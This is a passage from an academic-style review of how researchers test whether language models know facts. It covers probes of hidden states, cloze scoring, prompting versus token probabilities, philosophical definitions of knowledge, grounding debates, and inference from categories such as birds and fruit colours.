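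A trained probe recovered the right answer from the hidden states in 27–31% of the cases where the model's token prediction failed. The same probe trained on random labels was right in 10–15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine tokens. So the hidden states contained information about the right answer that the probe's training alone could not supply.

Two other ways of reading the states also found the right token in 23–43% of failures, but often on different questions. All three methods found it in only 10–16% of failures. Ruscio and Thompson therefore say only that a particular method can decode the token, not that the model knows the fact.

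They also changed the final state so that it favoured the right token as strongly as it does when the model answers correctly. This put the right token first in 83–92% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30–38%. The edit uses the right answer, so its success doesn't show that the model had the fact. Failures in which the token was already decodable were no easier to repair, so a decodable answer isn't necessarily one that the model nearly gave.

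Their most persuasive experiment used pairs of prompts that asked the same question in different formats, where the model answered one correctly and failed on the other. They copied the activations at the final position from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the network. This put the right token first in 56–89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the activations came from a different question. There were only 18–45 pairs per model, but in these cases a change of format was enough to stop the model from giving an answer it could clearly produce.

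In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues looked for a similar gap without examining the network's internals. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce 95–98% of the facts when given the preceding text, but failed to answer all four questions about a fact in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. The researchers interpret hidden knowledge as knowledge that a model can recall in some contexts but not others.

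Part of that gap follows from the scoring. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. Suppose a model passes any test or question 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two tests for 99% of facts and answer all four questions correctly for 66%, a gap of 33 points even though the tests and questions are equally difficult. Real results aren't independent, so the effect is smaller, but it still makes the gap a poor estimate of how much knowledge is hard to reach.

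Letting models reason before answering provides better evidence. With reasoning, they correctly answered questions about 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to answer directly, and only 5–20% of those they had not encoded. Answering these questions requires no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mostly helps models retrieve the facts.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) questions whether hidden states mark an answer as true. Disrupting hidden states at each layer showed that the components needed for correct answers were also needed for wrong answers based on strong associations. The paper concludes that the states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, correct or not. This is a serious problem for probes that classify single statements, but less of one for Gekhman and colleagues, who include wrong answers based on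 strong associations, such as "BMW".

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether probes predict a model's mistakes better from its own internal states than from another model's. Among three models of similar size, a model's own states had no consistent advantage overall, but they had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where the models disagreed. Much of what the probes detect therefore seems to be how hard a question is for models in general, with a smaller part specific to the model.

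### Asking the model in words

The Volvo table includes two measures based on token probabilities, the probability that Gemma generates an answer and the probability that it picks "correct" when asked to judge one. Judging gave a higher K than generation for every model and relation that Gekhman and colleagues tested. An earlier study of language tasks found nearly the reverse.

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking the model about them. One of their sentences is "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", and the next word should be "wings". In the direct test, they read the probability of "wings" after those words. In the other tests, they first asked a question such as "What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence?"

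Hu and Levy ran four experiments on three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the plausible ending of sentences such as "The archer released the", with "arrow" and "interview" as options, and tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Measuring the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave better results than asking them questions. The two kinds of score also agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because the model also has to understand the question and report on its own predictions.

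A model could correctly answer "green" when asked "What word is most likely to come next?" and "yellow" when asked "What colour are most bananas?", because the first question is about text and the second is about bananas. Hu and Levy's results are a reason to be cautious about the first kind of question, but they don't show that direct questions about the world work badly.

Instruction tuning changes the comparison because it trains models to answer questions and shifts their token probabilities towards the sort of text an assistant writes. A model may be unlikely to produce the bare statement that bananas are yellow, even if it would answer correctly when asked what colour they are.

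Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found signs of both effects in 17 instruction-tuned models of 0.6 to 35 billion parameters. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the models had to prefer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" to "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Comparing the two sentences' probabilities worked better than chance for every model, and for the small models it worked better than asking them. Some larger models did better when shown both sentences and asked which was better. The highest score, 95.3%, came from asking Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) this way. Asking about one sentence at a time worked worst.

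Pasternak suspected that the larger models' probability scores were lower because assistants rarely emphasise words unprompted. When he replaced capitals and italics with random symbols, which are even less likely in a reply, the probability scores fell further than the scores from choosing between sentences. Choosing was significantly better in twelve cases, up from five. This supports his explanation, although he had no untuned versions of the same models to compare.

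Asking a model directly isn't always better than measuring its token probabilities. In *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how strongly a weaker word such as "some" implies "not all", the two methods often disagreed, but neither was consistently better. A good answer also doesn't necessarily reveal the model's underlying probabilities. According to Pasternak, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no evidence that models consult their own probabilities when judging sentences, though he cautions that this is a null result. Both methods may be worth using if, as he suggests, asking tests how a model interprets text and probabilities test how it produces text.

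### Birds, bananas and other common knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues tested only facts about named people, products and works, so their 40% can't be applied to commonsense properties, where the evidence is more scattered. Wallat and colleagues' results on ConceptNet suggest that BERT's last layer loses some commonsense answers, although testing twelve layers gives the model twelve chances to answer correctly. Niu and colleagues' experiment on fruit colours is stronger evidence that a model can encode a colour that its predictions barely favour. But a distracting sentence in the prompt had weakened those predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary prompts miss colours that a model encodes.

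The pair measure would suit commonsense questions because it allows several right answers. For "Birds have ___", both "wings" and "feathers" could count as correct, and the model would only have to rank them above wrong answers like "horns" and "wheels".

The probe would be harder to control with colours, because a colour test may have only eleven possible answers, while Gekhman and colleagues chose relations with many. "Yellow" would then appear in both the training and the test questions, so the probe could learn that fruit is often yellow or red. Paik and colleagues' colour probes have the same problem. Holding out all fruit, instead of just bananas, would make the test stricter.

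### What a low cloze score supports

A low score shows that the model seldom ranks the keyed answer first with a particular template and list of answers. For someone who plans to use the model in just that way, this may be all that matters. As evidence about what the model has stored, a low score gives only an upper limit on what is missing. Using the same quantities as for the lower bound on stored facts,

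missing ≤ 1 − P@1 + lucky

If a model scores 20% and 5 points of that are luck, it lacks at most 85% of the facts. It could lack far fewer, and there is no way to tell from the score.

The evidence that a model lacks a fact is stronger when methods with different weaknesses all fail to find it. Suppose a model doesn't complete "Most limes are ___" with "green", gets the colour wrong when asked directly, and can't choose correctly between green and orange when given both. Suppose also that a probe tested on fruit it wasn't trained on does no better than one trained on shuffled labels. The simplest explanation is then that the model hasn't learned the colour of limes, although another prompt could still show that it has.

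How strongly each failure suggests missing knowledge depends on the model. A small or untuned model may be unable to handle the question, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge about limes. A large tuned model can usually handle the question but may be unlikely to produce the bare statement, so failing the cloze probe is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than answering the question wrongly.

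## When a correct completion counts as knowledge

Even if a model favoured "yellow" for bananas in every test, researchers could still disagree about whether it knows that bananas are yellow. Some count producing the right word as knowledge. Others require the model to give the same answer when the prompt is reworded, or to understand what "yellow" refers to.

Two correct completions illustrate the differences. A model completes "Most bananas are" with "yellow". It also completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", but only because the name sounds Swedish.

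### Five definitions from philosophy

Petroni and colleagues defined knowledge for LAMA as predicting the missing word, so both answers count. This definition is easy to test, and it may be enough for someone who only wants correct answers. But it doesn't consider how the model arrived at the word. A model can also meet it by succeeding on a single wording of the prompt, as Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge*.

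Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophers' definitions of knowledge to language models. In their versions, a model believes a statement if it has high confidence in that statement compared with the alternatives. The last two columns of the table show how the definitions apply to the two cases.

| Definition | What it requires | "Yellow" for bananas | "Sweden" from the name |
|---|---|---|---|
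| Coherent belief (Sartwell) | A true belief, belief in everything that follows from it, and no belief that contradicts it | Yes, if related answers agree | Yes, if related answers agree |
| Justified belief (Nozick) | A true belief with a reason that people can inspect | Yes, if there is a sound reason | Doubtful |
| Basic knowledge (Williamson) | The fact is in the model's store of knowledge | Depends on what the store is | Depends on what the store is |
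| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | A true belief that comes only from aiming at the truth | Doubtful | No |
| Useful belief (Austin) | A true belief that probably leads to other correct, relevant answers | Yes | Yes |

Requiring coherence doesn't exclude the guess about Lindgren. Sartwell argued that a lucky guess isn't knowledge because a guess isn't a belief, and a belief has to fit into a system of other beliefs. But a model that assumes Lindgren was Swedish will probably also answer that she spoke Swedish and grew up in Scandinavia, and these answers fit together because they all come from her name.

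The name is also a reason of sorts, but Lindgren was her married name, so it is evidence about her husband's family. Someone who took it for her birth name would reach a true conclusion through a false assumption. The philosopher Edmund Gettier used cases like this in 1963 to argue that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge. In a well-known example, a man mistakes a dog in a field for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. His conclusion is true because a real sheep is hidden there.

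Zagzebski's definition excludes the guess most clearly. Taken literally, it also excludes the banana answer, because training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was true. Fierro and colleagues suggest the more practical test of whether researchers can show from the network's internals that the model recalled the fact instead of guessing.

In 2024 they also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 62% agreed with Zagzebski's definition, as did 57% of the computer scientists. That definition excludes guesses, whereas most cloze studies use one that includes them. When asked whether language models currently know anything, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no.

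A strict coherence test creates a different problem for common sense. When Fierro and colleagues questioned Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), it answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. The researchers concluded that the model knows platypuses are mammals in the justified and useful senses, but not in the coherent-belief sense.

Most people would probably give the same four answers. "Mammals don't lay eggs" is what linguists call a generic, a general statement without a word such as "all" or "most". *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tolerance of exceptions as a hallmark of generics. Llama's answers contradict each other only if its "no" meant that no mammal at all lays eggs. A coherence test for commonsense facts has to allow for exceptions, and Austin's definition does, because it requires only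 that the related answers are probably right.

### Requiring the answer to survive rewording

Many researchers would add that a model must still give the right answer when the prompt is reworded, and change its answer when the meaning changes. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, illustrate the reasoning with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would start to suspect that the student had memorised the answers. Similarly, if a model answers "yellow" to one banana prompt and "green" to its paraphrases, the fact that bananas are yellow is no longer the best explanation of why it answered the first prompt correctly.

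This requirement works well for the banana case but poorly for the birthplace. In tests by Saynova and colleagues, models gave consistent answers even about invented people, because every paraphrase contained the same name. A better test would remove the name, as in "The author of *Pippi Longstocking* was born in". A model could then no longer guess from the name, but one that had stored Lindgren's birthplace could still fail if it didn't connect her with the book.

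Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar general objection, that a failure counts against a capacity only if nothing else explains it equally well. For example, models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters. People also fail in predictable ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they readily answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. We don't conclude from this that they don't know the story. A model that answers "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain may be making a similar mistake.

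This defence can excuse almost any failure. It also assumes that the model's internal knowledge is sound and only its expression goes wrong. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested that assumption by using probes to predict, from models' internal states, whether statements were true. Superficial changes to the statements made these predictions less accurate, across several kinds of probe and families of model. This suggests that some of the fragility is in the models' internal representations, not only in their choice of words. But a probe trained on ordinary sentences may be less accurate on unusual ones, so the probe could account for part of the drop.

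Researchers also haven't agreed on which failures matter. Answering "green" to "Most bananas are" seems much more serious than giving a wrong answer only when an irrelevant word is added before the sentence, but a consistency score usually counts each as one error.

### Words without meaning

Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a model can't learn meaning from text alone, because meaning connects words to the world and to what speakers intend, and text contains only the words. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the messages and eventually impersonates one of the speakers. It can use the word "coconut" correctly, but it has never seen the islands and couldn't pick out a coconut.

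On this view, neither answer is knowledge about the world. The model has learned that "yellow" goes with "bananas" and "Sweden" with certain names. Higher cloze scores wouldn't change this conclusion, because the objection is to what the model learned from, and the octopus could get every question right without knowing about the world.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference determines meaning. People understand "justice", which has no visible referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which can't refer to anything that exists. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" doesn't depend on any particular kind of object. A stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online, and people would still recognise it as something they pay for to have a letter delivered.

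Piantadosi and Hill therefore favour conceptual role theory, in which a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. Reference is an optional part of a concept's role. They think text can teach a model many of these relations because people's concepts produced the text. Similarly, physicists can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them.

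As one example, they cite a study in which a text-only model recovered much of the geometry of colour space, meaning which colours are close to which. In another study, models needed only a few examples to connect such a structure with real colours. The second result partly supports both sides. The models did need examples from outside the text, as Bender and Koller would expect, but they needed so few that the relations between the colour words must already have been largely right.

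If conceptual role theory is correct, a model can mean something by "yellow" when it relates the word properly to "orange", "lemon" and "ripe". One correct completion can't establish that the model does this. The theory also doesn't settle whether the model knows where Lindgren was born. A model could have a rich concept of Sweden, understand what it is to be born there, and still be guessing that Lindgren was.

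Other philosophers argue that text can supply reference too. People who have handled bananas write about them, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) treats a language model as another link in this chain of testimony. Most people's knowledge of distant places also depends on such chains. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) counts five standard positions in this debate, which differ on whether models have meanings based on inference or on reference, and on whether reference comes from causes inside or outside the model.

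*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) makes a newer sceptical argument about what any system could learn about speakers' intended meanings from text alone, however much text it had. For example, a speaker may say "The bananas are green" to mean that it's too early to eat them. A limit on learning intentions matters less for "Most bananas are [MASK]", which mainly tests the ordinary meanings of the words. The paper also notes that the most capable models no longer train on text alone, so the octopus is a better comparison for BERT than for them.

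### What the answer depends on

The most useful recent account for the two cases is Reynolds's *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026). Reynolds asks whether errors can affect a model's answers, setting aside whether its words have meaning. Reynolds calls a claim "answerable" to the world if a mismatch with the facts can influence whether someone produces, accepts or withdraws it. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is strongly answerable when it comes from a calibrated instrument, but only weakly answerable when a text-only model writes it because such numbers are typical of lab reports.

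A text-only model's answers can depend partly on the facts, because the people who wrote its training text see bananas, write about them and correct one another. If bananas had always been blue, the text would be different and so, presumably, would the model's answer. But if bananas turned blue tomorrow, the model would go on answering "yellow" until someone retrained it or gave it new information.

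The guess about Lindgren has little of the inherited connection. If she had been born in Norway with the same name, her biographers would have written that, but a model relying on the name would still answer "Sweden". The answer depends almost entirely on facts about people with Swedish names in general, rather than on facts about her.

This distinction is clearer than the usual one between stored knowledge and surface statistics, because everything a text-trained model has stored, including any fact it has memorised about Lindgren, came from the statistics of text. Grzankowski and colleagues make a related point about the claim that a model is "just predicting the next token". Predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can also be a logic problem, so both descriptions can be true. A tester learns more by finding out which regularity the model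 uses and where that regularity stops holding.

Average accuracy can hide the difference between storing facts and guessing them from names. Suppose that 90 of 100 people with Swedish names were born in Sweden and ten were born elsewhere. A model that guesses birthplaces from names alone gets 90 right. A second model has stored the birthplaces of half the people in each group and guesses the rest from their names, so it gets 95 right. The models differ by only five points overall, but among the ten people born elsewhere, the first gets none right and the second gets five.

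Names can also override what a prompt states. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), a study of how models recall facts in different languages, gives two examples. When a prompt said that Li Wei lived in Russia, Mistral (7 billion parameters) answered from the cultural origin of the name. When a prompt said that George Washington lived in India, Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) answered "United States". Only Llama 3 had a fact about the person to draw on. These are single examples, so they don't show how common either response is.

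People also guess nationality from names. According to *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026), someone who meets the name "Tanaka" thinks of famous people called Tanaka and infers that the person is Japanese. This is a sensible way to estimate a stranger's nationality, but a correct answer reached this way isn't evidence that a model has stored a particular person's birthplace.

### From birds to a bird

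With commonsense facts, the same kind of inference is often what a tester should want. Someone who knows only that a hoatzin is a bird can infer that it has feathers, and the inference is safe because practically all birds do. Most people would call this knowledge, even though the person has never read about or seen a hoatzin's feathers.

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, tested whether predicting the next token is enough to teach a model to infer properties from categories. They invented eight things with names such as "bisder" and "ruper" and arranged them in a family tree, in which closer relatives shared more properties. The training text stated these properties but never mentioned the categories. One further property appeared only with a single member of a pair, in sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely". The researchers then measured how readily the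 model extended it to the other member:

advantage = log p(relative's property | ruper) − average log p(unrelated things' properties | ruper)

They averaged this over several templates. A positive value means that the model gives "ruper" the properties of its close relative more than those of things further away in the tree. Because "ruper" never occurred with any of the properties in the formula, the model couldn't get this result from how often the words appeared together.

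Models from two families showed the advantage. It disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, so the models must have been using those properties to identify which things belonged together. Shared properties are still a pattern in text, but a less direct one than two words occurring side by side.

Given the same amount of text, larger models memorised the stated facts faster but extended them less. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that learning the categories is easier for a small model than storing every fact separately. The largest model had only 7 billion parameters and the tree was tiny, so the trend may not hold for models trained on far more text. But it does show that recalling facts and extending them are separate abilities.

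Sobotka and colleagues count a model as correct when it extends a property to a close relative, although nothing in the text establishes that rupers chubble bragely. They left out the exceptions that real categories have. A model that extends "can fly" from robins to penguins makes the same kind of inference and gets it wrong.

Some generalisations support inferences about individual cases better than others. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* gives examples ranging from "Squares have four sides", which has no exceptions, to "Birds fly", which is true of most birds. "Ducks lay eggs" is true only of some ducks, since males don't, and "Pit bulls attack children" is true of very few pit bulls. People may accept all four statements, but only the first guarantees that the next example will have the property.

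### What this changes for commonsense probes

If testers applied filters like those for names in LAMA to common sense without changes, they would remove every question that a model could answer from the category, including "Sparrows have [MASK]" and much of what people mean by common sense. Testers should keep such questions and add questions about exceptions. A model that answers "fly" for sparrows but not for penguins is using the category somewhat selectively, while one that ranks "wood" highly as the material of almost everything, including butter, is still relying on a shortcut.

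Typical colour differs from having feathers, because knowing that something is a fruit doesn't tell you whether it's yellow. A model has to learn the colours of bananas, limes and plums more or less separately, much as it has to learn each country's capital. So although "bananas are yellow" is a general fact about bananas, a colour probe is closer to a test of recall than a body-part probe is. Leafy vegetables, which are mostly green, are a partial exception. Averaging colours and body parts into one commonsense score would combine two abilities that Sobotka and colleagues found don't always go together.

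Invented nouns such as "blicket" could separately test whether a model is confident when the prompt supports an answer and uncertain when it doesn't. The tester should reward confidence that a blicket has feathers if the prompt describes it as a bird, and uncertainty about its colour if the prompt describes it as a fruit.

The wording of the general statement should also matter. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) adapts an earlier psychology experiment to models that accept pictures. It tells a model that bears, all bears or some bears have an unfamiliar hormone, then tests whether the model concludes that a particular bear has it. A model that follows the meaning should draw this conclusion more readily after "all" than after "some", while one that merely links "bear" with the hormone would treat the two statements alike.
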